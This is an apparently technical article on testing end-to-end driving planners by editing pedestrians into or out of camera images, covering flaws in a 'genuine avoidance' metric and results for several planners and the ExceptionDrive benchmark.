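The rule is easiest to check with invented planners whose behaviour is known. The scene is again a car at 8 metres per second with a stationary pedestrian 12 metres ahead. One planner brakes at 4 m/s² when the pedestrian is in view and stops after 8 metres. Another plans 6 metres whatever is on the road. A third brakes like the first, but goes back to planning the full 20 metres if the image is darkened with the pedestrian still in it. A fourth responds to the pedestrian by planning a steady 9.2 metres per second.

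Every planner except the 6-metre one has the same blind plan, which is to drive 20 metres at constant speed. Only the third planner reacts to the lighting. The results follow from the definitions above, with 26 samples per plan.

| Planner | *F* | Gain in mean clearance | Hazard sensitivity | Genuine avoidance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 4.21 m | +0.82 m | +0.79 | Yes |
| Always plans 6 metres | 0 m | 0 m | Not scored | No |
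| Brakes, but shifts equally when relit | 4.21 m | +0.82 m | +0.79 | No |
| Speeds up to 9.2 m/s | 1.50 m | +0.60 m | +0.11 | Yes |

For the first planner, the four readings work as intended. The blind plan drives through the pedestrian and the braking plan does not, so *A* and *C* both rise from 0 to 1. The blind plan comes within 1 metre at the 1.3-second sample, which gives it a *T* of 0.52. The braking plan never comes that close, so *T* rises by 0.48. Mean clearance increases by 0.82 metres, which adds tanh(0.82) = 0.68. The four changes sum to 3.16, and their mean is 0.79.

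The 6-metre planner never comes near the pedestrian, even in its blind plan, so the case doesn't count as needing a reaction and the planner gets no hazard sensitivity score. Its specificity is 1. Its habit of always planning a short distance shows up only in exposure, the planned distance divided by the distance the human drove. Exposure is 0.3 on an empty street where the human covers 20 metres, and 0.75 in this scene if the human braked as the first planner does.

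The third planner has the same hazard sensitivity as the first, and only the comparison with *I* separates them. But rejecting it may be a mistake, because darkening makes pedestrians much fainter, and the planner may respond properly by day but fail to detect the pedestrian in the dark. The tester can check this by also darkening the frame that has no pedestrian. If the plan is again 20 metres, the pedestrian has no effect in the dark, which points to poor detection at night. If the plan is longer than 20 metres, the planner still shortens it for the pedestrian but drives faster in the dark. Either fault would be serious, but neither would mean that the daytime response was accidental.

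The fourth planner speeds up and drives into the pedestrian, and the rule counts this as genuine avoidance.

### Distance regained after a collision

The accelerating planner passes because mean clearance covers the whole plan, including the part after the collision. A plan is a list of positions, so nothing in the calculation stops the car when it hits someone. For the first 1.3 seconds, the faster plan is closer to the pedestrian than the blind plan is. It then passes through the pedestrian's position and finishes 11 metres beyond them, compared with 8 metres for the blind plan. This extra distance outweighs the clearance lost on the approach, so the mean is higher.

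Hazard sensitivity is less affected because three of its four terms don't increase with distance gained after a collision. Both plans hit the pedestrian, so *A* and *C* don't change, and *T* falls by 0.08 because the faster car gets close sooner. But the gain in mean clearance contributes 0.54, so the score is +0.11 when it should be negative.

The same flaw lowers the scores of planners that stop. The blind plan regains distance after driving through the pedestrian, while a car that has stopped stays close to them for the rest of the plan. In this scene, the blind plan ends 6.6 metres clear of the pedestrian, and the plan that brakes at 4 m/s² ends 2.6 metres clear.

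| Response | Outcome | Gain in mean clearance | Hazard sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up to 10 m/s | Hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s | +1.03 m | +0.16 |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | Hits the pedestrian at 4.6 m/s | −0.84 m | −0.15 |
| Brakes at 3.5 m/s² | Stops 2.9 m from the pedestrian | +0.33 m | +0.70 |
| Brakes at 8 m/s², pedestrian 6.5 m ahead | Stops 2.5 m from the pedestrian | −2.54 m | +0.44 |

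Speeding up to 10 m/s increases mean clearance more than braking at 4 m/s² and stopping safely, and it also passes the 0.15 threshold for hazard sensitivity. Braking too gently to avoid the collision gets a negative score, although it nearly halves the impact speed.

In the last two rows, the planner stops in time, but neither stop counts as genuine avoidance because the gain in mean clearance is below 0.5 metres. With the pedestrian 12 metres ahead, a planner has to brake at about 3.7 m/s² to pass the test. In the emergency stop, the car brakes about as hard as a passenger car can on a dry road, yet its mean clearance is 2.5 metres lower than if it had driven through the pedestrian.

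This also affects the scaling measure. A planner that stops in time for both pedestrians scores 0.79 when the nearer danger is 12 metres away and 0.44 when it is 6.5 metres away. Its score falls as the required deceleration rises, so the correlation can be negative even for a planner that brakes exactly as hard as it should. The correlation was still slightly positive for the human paths, so this effect doesn't always make it negative, but a negative correlation alone is weak evidence that a planner responds too little to serious hazards.

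The flaw is largest when the blind plan reaches the pedestrian early and then continues for a long way. At 4 metres per second with a pedestrian 8 metres ahead, the blind plan passes them only after 2 seconds and then has 2 metres left to move away from them. The flaw can therefore affect the replays at 8 metres per second more than those at 4.

In Yang and colleagues' data, 15 of the 787 cases that needed a reaction counted as genuine avoidance. Some of those 15 could be accelerations through the pedestrian, and some of the other 772 could be stops that the rule missed, so the true number could be higher or lower. Collision rates and planned distances don't depend on the average, so they are a better check on whether the planners responded so little.

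### Repairing the rule

The smallest fix is to require that the original plan not touch the pedestrian (*A* = 1). This rejects both accelerating plans and keeps the one that brakes at 4 m/s². The 6-metre planner also meets this condition, so the other conditions are still needed to show that the pedestrian caused the change.

Adding a no-contact condition doesn't make the rule detect the two safe stops it missed. To detect them, the tester has to replace the gain in mean clearance with the gain in smallest clearance, measured in metres and without *C*'s limits. The blind plan's smallest clearance is about −1.4 metres, because it drives through the pedestrian's position. Braking at 3.5 m/s² raises this to about 1.5 metres and the emergency stop raises it to 1.1, so both gains are well above a threshold of 0.5 metres. Speeding up leaves the smallest clearance almost unchanged. The threshold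 on *F* is then no longer redundant, because two plans can be far apart at the point of closest approach and still be close together on average.

Requiring the car to stop short of the pedestrian would also reject the accelerating plans. This condition is sensible for a stationary pedestrian in a narrow lane, but it is too strict elsewhere because it would reject plans that steer around the pedestrian, or that slow down and pass behind someone who is crossing.

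The no-contact condition needs a better outline of the car than a disc, which ignores the car's length. A plan that stops with the car's centre 2 metres from a pedestrian straight ahead would meet the condition even though the bumper would have hit them. *ExceptionDrive* avoids this by sweeping a rectangle the size of the car along the plan and checking whether it overlaps the hazard.

Regulators already judge emergency braking by whether the car avoids contact. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 notice from the US road-safety agency, describes a federal standard that requires new cars to avoid collisions with pedestrians and vehicles ahead in a series of tests. The agency proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to 2031, partly because current systems don't consistently avoid contact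 at high speed or in low light. These tests measure whether a real car avoids the collision, while the paired test also checks whether the planner was responding to the pedestrian.

If the pedestrian is too close for any plan to avoid them, a no-contact condition fails every planner equally. The tester can then grade the speed of the impact. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, a test in which planners drive through reconstructed street scenes, give 5 points for avoiding the collision and otherwise use this formula:

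score = 4 · max(0, 1 − v_impact / v_reference)

The reference speed is the impact speed if the planner does nothing, which is 8 m/s in the scene above. Braking at 2 m/s² lowers the impact speed to 4.6 m/s and earns 1.7 points, while both accelerating plans earn 0. In a paired test, the blind plan's impact speed can serve as the reference, so the score measures how much seeing the pedestrian reduced the impact speed.

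Ljungbergh and colleagues saw cars accelerate towards a hazard when they tested planners with an added step that moves each planned position away from nearby obstacles. Because this step adjusts the positions one at a time, it sometimes pushed them to the far side of the obstacle. The car then steered into the other vehicle and sped up just before the impact.

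## What the full test found in six released planners

Yang and colleagues applied the full test to six planners with public weights. They counted genuine avoidance in the 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore and in replays of those scenes at higher speeds. They measured exposure, hazard sensitivity, scaling and specificity on 236 nuScenes frames with a pedestrian near the car, 88 from Boston and 148 from Singapore.

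### The planners and their training

| Planner | Sensors | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | Front camera | NAVSIM |
| DiffusionDrive | Front camera | NAVSIM |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | Front cameras and LiDAR | NAVSIM |
| SimLingo | Front camera | CARLA simulator |
| AutoVLA | Three cameras, four frames each | nuPlan and nuScenes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Four cameras, four frames each | NVIDIA's own recordings and public datasets |

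All six also receive the car's speed or recent motion. nuPlan is the larger collection of drives from which NAVSIM takes its scenes.

LTF stands for Latent TransFuser. The original TransFuser merges camera images with LiDAR data, and the latent version replaces the LiDAR data with learned values. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a newer planner of the same design.

DiffusionDrive starts from a fixed set of typical human paths, such as a left turn or a straight line. It adds noise to each path, refines them all to fit the scene, and picks one of the results. Training corrects only the path closest to the one the human drove. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *DiffusionDriveV2* that many of the other paths lead to collisions. Their planner starts from DiffusionDrive's weights and adds reinforcement learning, in which a program scores every candidate path and penalises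 each one that collides.

*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a small vision-language model on 3.1 million samples of a rule-based program driving in CARLA. The scenarios include jaywalkers, but all the driving images are synthetic. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to imitate human drivers, then tunes it by reinforcement learning with the NAVSIM score as the reward. The tuning raised that score from 80.5 to 89.1. Alpamayo 1.5 is the largest of the six, with about 10 billion parameters. NVIDIA lists 80,000 hours of driving video as its main training data (*Alpamayo-1.5-10B*, 2026).

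The test used images that were unfamiliar to some of the planners. Yang and colleagues consider the nuScenes frames unfamiliar to SimLingo and the three planners trained on NAVSIM, and the NAVSIM scenes unfamiliar only to SimLingo. They count both datasets as familiar to Alpamayo 1.5 because its training data include NAVSIM paths and questions about nuScenes scenes. Counting nuScenes as familiar is generous, since answering questions about a scene is different from planning a path through it. NVIDIA also tested the model only with its own camera arrangement, which the nuScenes cameras only roughly match.

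### How often the planners avoided the pedestrian

In 787 cases, the blind plan came within 1 metre of the pedestrian. Seeing the pedestrian led to genuine avoidance in 15 of them, or 1.9 percent. If the cases were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 1 to 3 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that because many cases share a scene.

The typical plan hardly changed. For every planner, the median change was at most 3 centimetres in clearance and at most 8 centimetres in planned distance. Planned distance is a useful check because it doesn't share the flaws of the rule for genuine avoidance. But a planner that braked hard in a third of its cases could still have a median change of zero, because a median describes only the middle case.

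Collision rates would reveal such a minority, but they also hardly changed. On the nuScenes frames, removing the pedestrian from the image changed each planner's rate of collision with the pedestrian's recorded path by at most 0.4 percentage points at the recorded speed and 3.9 points at 8 metres per second.

A rate can stay stable because changes cancel out, so Yang and colleagues also counted the cases in which the outcome changed. When DiffusionDrive could see the pedestrian, nine collisions became clear passes and five clear passes became collisions. For SimLingo, the counts were 21 and 30. For each of the other four planners, both counts were five or lower. Chance could easily produce all these differences (p ≥ 0.26), but with so few cases, a modest benefit is still possible. If four out of five of a planner's changes were improvements on average, nine improvements in 14 changes would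 not be surprising.

At the recorded speed, 35 of the 1,476 cases met all the conditions for genuine avoidance, including that removing the person moved the plan more than relighting did. Only one of them was among the 53 cases that needed a reaction. In the other 34, the blind plan already left at least a metre of clearance. Some of this avoidance may have been sensible caution, such as giving extra room to somebody at the kerb. These results show that the planners can sometimes move away from a person, but not that they do so when a reaction is needed.

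Imperfect edits are unlikely to explain the low count. If an edit leaves part of the pedestrian behind and the planner avoids it, the blind plan is safe and the case isn't counted. In the detector check, 8.5 percent of removals failed. If the same share of avoidance cases were missed, the true number would be about 16 instead of 15. The missing relit plans at the replayed speeds can't explain the low count either.

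#### Which way the plans moved

Of 121 cases in which the plan moved, Yang and colleagues found that clearance increased in 43 and decreased in 42. They conclude that the movement is not aimed away from the pedestrian.

That conclusion depends heavily on SimLingo, whose plan moved in more scenes than the other five planners' plans combined. It moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times, with a median clearance loss of 0.59 metres. The main problem with the other five planners is that they seldom respond, not that they respond in a random direction. When their plans did move, they moved away from the pedestrian 30 times and towards the pedestrian 10 times. DiffusionDrive had a median clearance gain of 2.16 metres.

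### Six profiles

The table lists the planners in order of exposure, the length of the plan compared with the distance the human drove. The collision rates are for the replays at 8 metres per second.

| Planner | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.14) | 0.76 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
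| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | 0.78 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.65 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.05) | 0.76 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.02) | 0.84 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | 0.44 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

No planner reaches the lowest acceptable hazard sensitivity of 0.15, and the recorded human path scores 0.57. Only Alpamayo 1.5 reaches the accepted specificity of 0.8.

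#### Safe because the plan is short

DiffusionDrive's plans cover half the distance the human drove, and LTF's cover about four-fifths. Both planners' paths rarely reach the pedestrian's position, whether or not the pedestrian is in the image. Yang and colleagues warn that this protection lasts only while the plans stay short, so anyone who retrains these planners to drive farther should measure their hazard sensitivity again.

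The plans may be short because the data was unfamiliar. To fit nuScenes images to these planners, the researchers cropped them to the wide, low format of NAVSIM's front view. On NAVSIM, Zou and colleagues list a progress score of 82.2 out of 100 for DiffusionDrive, measured against what a rule-based reference planner can safely cover. A planner that habitually drove half as far as people do would probably score lower. DiffusionDrive also came close to pedestrians more often on NAVSIM. Its plan came within 1 metre of the pedestrian in less than 1.5 seconds in 13.4 percent of the Singapore scenes where the car was moving, compared with 3.2 percent in the nuScenes frames from Boston. This is only a loose comparison because the scenes differ, but a planner that is safe on one dataset may not be safe on another.

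A profile also applies only to the trained weights that were tested, not to every planner with the same design. KE:SAI first trained its version of LTF to interpret the images and added the speed input only in a later stage, to keep the planner from simply continuing at its current speed. This planner has only 68 million parameters but scored higher than Alpamayo 1.5 in the AlpaSim driving simulator. The older LTF's low hazard sensitivity therefore doesn't show how the newer one would do in the removal test.

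#### Human-like distance without yielding

AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 plan about as far as the human drove, so they don't avoid collisions through short plans. Whether the pedestrian was visible had almost no effect on their hazard sensitivity scores or collision rates. For Alpamayo 1.5, this agrees with Cercola and colleagues, who found on recorded drives that its planned distance follows the car's speed much more closely than it follows the distance to a stationary obstacle.

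Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions depend on how far a planner plans to drive, not on what it perceives. The figures only partly support this. With the pedestrian visible, the rank correlation between exposure and collisions is 0.77, but Alpamayo 1.5 is a clear exception. It plans slightly farther than AutoVLA relative to the human but collides about a third as often, possibly because the two planners were tested on different sets of frames. Alpamayo 1.5 could use only 170 of the 236 frames because it needs 1.6 seconds of earlier motion and 6.4 seconds of later recording within the same drive.

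#### A weak response that may be real

DiffusionDriveV2 has the highest hazard sensitivity and the only interval entirely above zero. It also has the fewest collisions, and its collision rate doubles from 3.1 to 6.1 percent when the pedestrian is removed. However, the effect is based on very few cases, as these percentages are consistent with four and eight collisions in a sample of 131.

DiffusionDriveV2's training could plausibly explain the difference, since it penalised collisions, whereas DiffusionDrive was only trained to imitate people. But DiffusionDriveV2 is also the only planner in this comparison with LiDAR, so the difference could come from the sensor. Removing the pedestrian from only the images, and then from only the LiDAR data, would show which of the two DiffusionDriveV2 relies on.

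The response may come with unnecessary movement. A specificity of 0.65 corresponds to a steady shift of about 22 centimetres when the pedestrian requires no reaction, compared with about 9 centimetres for Alpamayo 1.5.

#### Much movement, little protection

SimLingo plans to travel more than twice as far as the human driver and has the highest collision rate. Its specificity of 0.44 corresponds to a shift of about 41 centimetres when no reaction is needed. Its plan therefore changes a lot when the pedestrian is removed, but having the pedestrian in the input makes the plan no safer.

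SimLingo's training in simulation is a serious confound. It was trained on CARLA images, but both datasets contain real photographs, so it may fail to recognise a real pedestrian, misjudge distances on a real street, or plan badly on any unfamiliar image. Yang and colleagues think a test at a new site should reveal this gap between simulation and reality. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use SimLingo on real roads without further training. But the result doesn't show that SimLingo ignores pedestrians in CARLA, or that its design is worse than the others. Removing pedestrians from CARLA scenes would test its response on familiar images.

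#### Response and danger

For five of the six planners, hazard sensitivity fell slightly as the required deceleration rose, with rank correlations from −0.28 to −0.13. Of these, only DiffusionDrive and SimLingo have intervals wholly below zero. DiffusionDriveV2 had a positive correlation of 0.23, but its interval includes zero. The negative correlations are only weak evidence that the planners respond less to greater danger, but they do not suggest that the planners respond strongly in the most urgent cases despite their low averages.

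### What the standard scores missed

Open-loop displacement error hardly changed when Yang and colleagues removed the pedestrian from the image. The largest change was for SimLingo, whose error rose from 3.28 to 3.35 metres. For DiffusionDriveV2, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, the error fell slightly, so their plans were closer to the human driver's path without the pedestrian. The benchmark's frontal collision rate changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, and its pedestrian collision rate by at most 3.0.

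They take this as evidence that the score can't show whether a planner saw the pedestrian. But if a plan barely changes, no score calculated from it can change much. For AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, the stable error mostly results from stable plans. SimLingo is better evidence against the score, because its plans often moved by tens of centimetres while its average error changed by only 7 centimetres.

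To stand in for NAVSIM's leaderboard, they calculated the NAVSIM v2 score on all 783 test scenes from Singapore, then on the 246 scenes near a pedestrian. Among scenes with a moving car, the last column gives the share in which the plan came within 1 metre of the pedestrian in less than 1.5 seconds. Ranks are in brackets.

| Planner | Score, all scenes | Score, near pedestrians | Early close approaches |
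|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.683 (1) | 0.414 (5) | 20.7% (4) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.663 (2) | 0.788 (1) | 19.5% (3) |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.652 (3) | 0.371 (6) | 22.0% (5) |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.535 (4) | 0.775 (2) | 13.4% (1) |
| LTF | 0.509 (5) | 0.774 (3) | 15.9% (2) |
| SimLingo | 0.359 (6) | 0.617 (4) | 56.1% (6) |

The two rankings by score are unrelated (rank correlation −0.09). AutoVLA drops from first to fifth, and DiffusionDriveV2 drops from third to last. This is because the score's checks for following the map account for 95 percent of the differences between planners over all scenes. A planner can therefore lead the all-scene ranking by following the map well, regardless of how it behaves near people.

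The score near pedestrians may also partly reward planners for staying stopped rather than for avoiding pedestrians, because the car was stationary in most of those scenes. SimLingo's scores are somewhat uncertain because its plans last 2.5 seconds and NAVSIM needs 4, so the researchers extended its motion to fill the gap. When they made the car hold its last position instead, SimLingo's score over all scenes rose to 0.47, which is still the lowest.

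#### Simple measures did about as well

Yang and colleagues then asked which measurements could have predicted the planners' ranking in the last column. They used only measurements from other data, as a buyer would have to before deploying a planner at a new site.

| Measurement | Needs edited images? | Agreement with the order in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, Boston | Yes | 0.83 |
| Pedestrian collision rate, nuScenes | No | 0.81 |
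| Early close approaches, Boston | No | 0.77 |
| Exposure, Boston | No | −0.77 |
| Displacement error, nuScenes | No | 0.43 |
| Removal compared with relighting, Boston | Yes | −0.37 |
| NAVSIM score, all scenes | No | 0.09 |

Exposure has a negative value because planners that planned farther kept clear less often. It is part of the test, but calculating it requires only the original plan and the human's recorded path. A tester who only wants to rank planners by how often they come close to pedestrians could count collisions on ordinary recordings and get almost the same ranking as with the best measure based on edits. The researchers accept this and say their measures do not replace such counts. The edits show why a planner keeps clear, which matters when the planner or the site is about to change.

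The small differences at the top of the table mean little. With six planners, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none in the table does. A few scenes could also change the order in Singapore. The percentages there are consistent with a sample of 82 scenes, in which Alpamayo 1.5 had 16 early close approaches, AutoVLA 17 and DiffusionDriveV2 18. If Alpamayo 1.5 had had two more and DiffusionDriveV2 two fewer, the agreement for specificity would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.49.

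### How many frames each verdict needs

To estimate the cost of the test, Yang and colleagues took the 170 nuScenes frames that all six planners could use. They repeatedly drew a random sample of *n* frames, recalculated each measure, and recorded how much the results varied over 400 draws. They then fitted this formula:

sd(n) = a · √(1/n − 1/M)

Here sd(n) is the standard deviation of the results, M is the number of frames in the pool (170), and *a* describes how much the measure varies from frame to frame. The formula includes 1/M because the pool is limited. A sample of all 170 frames is the same every time, so its results don't vary. For a new site with many more frames, the term becomes negligible and the standard deviation is about a/√n.

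The fitted value of *a* shows how many frames a verdict needs. An estimate is clearly different from a reference value when the gap δ between them is larger than about two standard deviations, so:

n ≈ (1.96 · a / δ)²

If *a* is 1, the tester needs about 16 frames for a gap of 0.5 and about 1,540, roughly a hundred times as many, for a gap of 0.05.

| Verdict | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| Relighting moves the plan more than removing the pedestrian | At most 14 |
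| Exposure differs from the human's: DiffusionDrive, LTF, DiffusionDriveV2, SimLingo | At most 51 |
| Exposure differs from the human's: AutoVLA, Alpamayo 1.5 | Hundreds to thousands |
| Hazard sensitivity differs from zero | 57 to 1,326 |

AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 need so many frames for exposure because they plan almost exactly as far as people drive. This is a good result for both planners and doesn't mean the measurement failed.

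The estimates for hazard sensitivity are much less certain. The formula fits exposure, specificity and the relighting ratio closely (R² of at least 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit), but for hazard sensitivity R² falls as low as 0.26. Only frames that need a reaction count towards this measure, so a sample of 50 frames may contain only a few that count. For four planners, the estimated number of frames needed also exceeds the 170 available, so it is an extrapolation. SimLingo has no usable estimate because its score is too close to zero for any realistic sample to distinguish it from zero.

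Ranking the planners takes fewer frames than measuring each one precisely. With 10 frames, 96 percent of samples ranked the planners by exposure in close to the full order (rank correlation of at least 0.6). With 40 frames, 99 percent did so for specificity. For hazard sensitivity, the share was only 84 percent even with 90 frames, and that figure is probably too high because a sample of 90 contains more than half of the frames that determine the full order.

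Yang and colleagues count each frame as 5 seconds of driving near a pedestrian, so 51 frames take about four minutes and 1,326 take nearly two hours. A test car would need to drive much longer to collect that many frames, because most driving is not near a pedestrian. The frame counts may also be too low if frames from the same drive resemble each other, because each randomly drawn frame is counted as separate evidence.

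Most buyers only need to know whether a planner's hazard sensitivity is high enough, which can take fewer frames to determine than whether it is exactly zero. The existing frames already show that five planners fall short of the acceptable 0.15, since their intervals in the table of profiles lie wholly below it, even where the frames can't show whether a planner responds a little or not at all. The interval of DiffusionDriveV2 extends only to 0.16.

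### From Boston to Singapore

Yang and colleagues checked whether results from one site held at another. They pre-registered this test, fixing their predictions and the rules for judging them before calculating any result for the new site. They based seven predictions on the 88 frames from Boston, where traffic drives on the right, and tested them on the 148 frames from Singapore, where it drives on the left.

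The test covers five planners. The researchers replaced an earlier version of Alpamayo with Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA released after the registration. They measured Alpamayo 1.5 in both cities at once, so its results could not count as predictions. Including the earlier version changes none of the verdicts.

| Prediction | Result in Singapore | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| Relighting moves every planner's plan more than removal does | Highest upper limit of the ratio: 0.70 | Yes |
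| Hazard sensitivity is below 0.15, including its upper limit | Upper limits of 0.18 for DiffusionDrive and 0.20 for DiffusionDriveV2 | No |
| The exposure order carries over, with SimLingo highest and DiffusionDrive lowest | Rank correlation 0.90 | Yes |
| The specificity order carries over, with SimLingo lowest | Rank correlation 0.60 | Yes |
| More than 70 percent of 15 scores stay within their Boston intervals | 60 percent | No |
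| Planners change less between cities if relighting and removal move their plans in less similar directions | Strong correlation in the opposite direction (−0.90) | No |
| SimLingo collides most, at similar rates with and without the pedestrian | Difference of 2.7 percentage points | Yes |

The prediction about hazard sensitivity failed mainly because the estimates were too imprecise. The two planners scored 0.09 and 0.11 in Singapore, below the threshold, but 148 frames were too few to rule out values above it.

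The shift in the scores looks more real. If the cities differed only by random variation, about 88 percent of the scores, or 13 of the 15, should have stayed inside their Boston intervals, given samples of 88 and 148 frames. Only nine did. Scores for the same planner are related, so this is not a formal test, but it supports the researchers' advice to carry over the order of the planners and not the exact values.

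The evidence that the specificity order carries over between cities is weaker than the table suggests. The correlation was 0.60, exactly the minimum the prediction required, and most of it comes from SimLingo, which had the lowest specificity in both cities. Among the other four planners, the correlation is only 0.2. The Boston results therefore predicted that SimLingo would again be the least steady, but were little help in predicting how the rest would compare. The evidence for the exposure order is more convincing, since a correlation of 0.90 among five planners means that only two adjacent planners swapped ranks.

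Both cities are in nuScenes, so the cameras and their positions on the car stayed the same. Moving a planner to a different vehicle also changes the cameras, which can greatly affect how it responds. Theodoridis and colleagues, who inserted hazards instead of removing them, tested Alpamayo 1.5 on NAVSIM scenes and on scenes from the NVIDIA dataset that was part of its training data. With 2 seconds' notice of a standing pedestrian, seeing the pedestrian raised the share of safe plans about twice as much on the NVIDIA scenes as on the NAVSIM scenes, although most plans on the NVIDIA scenes were still unsafe. Part of the weak response that Yang and colleagues measured in Alpamayo 1.5 may therefore come from unfamiliar cameras.

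## Inserting a hazard that was not there

Removal works only for recorded hazards, and datasets of ordinary driving contain few people stepping out from behind a van and almost no collapsed road surfaces. An insertion edit adds such a hazard to a recording of an uneventful drive. In this case, the planner produces the blind plan from the unaltered image, and the tester compares it with the plan for the edited image.

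Insertion also avoids the problem of recorded motion that already includes braking for the hazard. The human driver never saw the hazard, so the car's speed and acceleration contain no reaction to it. If the planner brakes harder for the edited image than for the original, the ego status can't be the cause.

After a hazard is inserted, the recorded human path is no longer a valid reference, because it may run straight through the new object. Software testers have dealt with this by checking only whether the car's behavior changes in the right direction. One rule in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) is that adding a pedestrian in front of the car should lower its speed. *AutoMT* (2025) applies such rules to real driving images, using a diffusion model to add the object and a video model to generate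 the frames that follow. These rules need no reference path, but a car can pass by slowing slightly and still hit the pedestrian, or fail because it steered safely around them without slowing. A stricter test requires the hazard's position on the ground.

### Two ways to add an object

The other drawback is that the inserted object may look wrong or sit in the wrong place. Theodoridis and colleagues choose the position in advance, placing a 3D model of a pedestrian or another car at the point that the car's front bumper reached 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds after the current frame. LiDAR points near that spot give the ground height, and the camera calibration gives the object's size and position in each view and each earlier frame. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow change. The lighting is approximate, and the objects cast no directional shadow in sunlight, but a separate detector found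 99.3 percent of them in the front camera's image.

Luo, Sun and colleagues instead built *ExceptionDrive* by giving written instructions to an image-editing model. This let them add hazards that are hard to build as 3D models, such as a collapsed road surface. However, the editing model may also alter other parts of the picture, and no geometric check keeps the camera views consistent. They also had to work out the hazard's position on the ground afterwards.

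### How ExceptionDrive builds its cases

Luo and colleagues defined 21 tasks in six families: sudden emergence, lane blockage, bypass and gap conflicts, signal and rule conflicts, intersection conflicts, and road-surface hazards. Each task specifies the kind of street it needs, what to add and where, the area the car must stay out of, and the acceptable responses. The same parked vehicle may require a stop if it blocks the lane but allow a careful bypass if there is room beside it.

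Combining the 21 tasks with 850 nuScenes scenes gives 17,850 possible cases. A vision-language model judged whether each scene suited the task and rejected cases where the hazard would create an ambiguous conflict or require large changes to the image. For the remaining 3,446 cases, the model chose the camera views and the hazard's location and wrote the editing instructions. After the edit, a vision-language model checked that the hazard was correct and plausible, that the views were consistent with each other, and that the background was intact. The final benchmark has 3,181 pairs of images.

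People then inspected 168 of the approved pairs and passed 163, so about 3 percent of the approved pairs are faulty, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 7 percent. That is a good result for the hazards, but manual checks are less reliable for the background.

Luo and colleagues located each hazard with BEVFormer, a network that combines several camera views into a top-down representation of the scene. It outputs the four ground corners of the hazard region *H*. For a physical hazard, *H* is the ground that the hazard occupies or makes undrivable. For a red light or a right-of-way conflict, *H* is the area that the car must not enter. Luo and colleagues checked each region against the intended location, the images and the camera calibration. An inserted hazard has no lidar returns, so its distance can only be estimated from the images. If *H* is placed 1 metre too close to the car,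 a plan that stops half a metre short of the hazard is wrongly counted as entering *H*.

The navigation command and the historical information stay the same for both images. If the historical information includes earlier camera frames, the hazard will appear only in the newest frame the planner receives. A weak response to an object that appears so suddenly would be less clearly a fault.

### Four measures

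In the formulas below, *u* is 1 if the area the car's outline sweeps along the plan overlaps *H* and 0 otherwise, *d* is the smallest distance between that area and *H*, and d_safe is the required clearance. Each measure is an average over all cases.

unsafe rate = mean of u

clearance compliance = mean of (1 − u) · min(d / d_safe, 1)

proximity response = mean of (1 − u) · d_safe / (|d − d_safe| + d_safe)

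trajectory shift = mean distance between the two plans at matching times

Trajectory shift is the same quantity as the displacement *F* in the removal test. Proximity response is meant to show whether the planner keeps about the required distance from the hazard or far more than necessary. The table shows how proximity response differs from clearance compliance for a single plan.

| Smallest distance to the hazard region | Clearance compliance | Proximity response |
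|---|---|---|
| Plan enters the region | 0 | 0 |
| Almost touches it | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half the required clearance | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Exactly the required clearance | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the required clearance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four times the required clearance | 1 | 0.25 |

A plan that almost touches a pedestrian has the same proximity response as one that leaves twice the required space. Luo and colleagues therefore base their safety comparisons on the unsafe rate and clearance compliance.

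### Results for seven planners

Four of the seven planners use vision-language models: Impromptu VLA, OmniDrive, AutoVLA and LightEMMA. The last column of the table is clearance compliance divided by the share of plans that stayed out of the region. It shows how much of the required clearance those plans kept on average.

| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance compliance | Proximity response | Trajectory shift | Clearance kept by plans that stayed out |
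|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 18.6% | 1.57 m | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 18.9% | 2.20 m | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 1.68 m | 91% |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 13.5% | 1.68 m | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 1.97 m | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 1.40 m | 57% |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 1.25 m | 62% |

Every planner entered the hazard region in at least 78 percent of cases. AutoVLA's compliance is half of ST-P3's, but its unsafe rate is only 4 points higher. Most of the difference in compliance comes from how much room the planners left when they stayed out of the region. Compliance therefore depends on the required clearance, d_safe, and the main paper gives no value for it. If d_safe were very small, compliance would approach the share of plans that stayed out, which is 22 percent for ST-P3 and 18 percent for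 AutoVLA.

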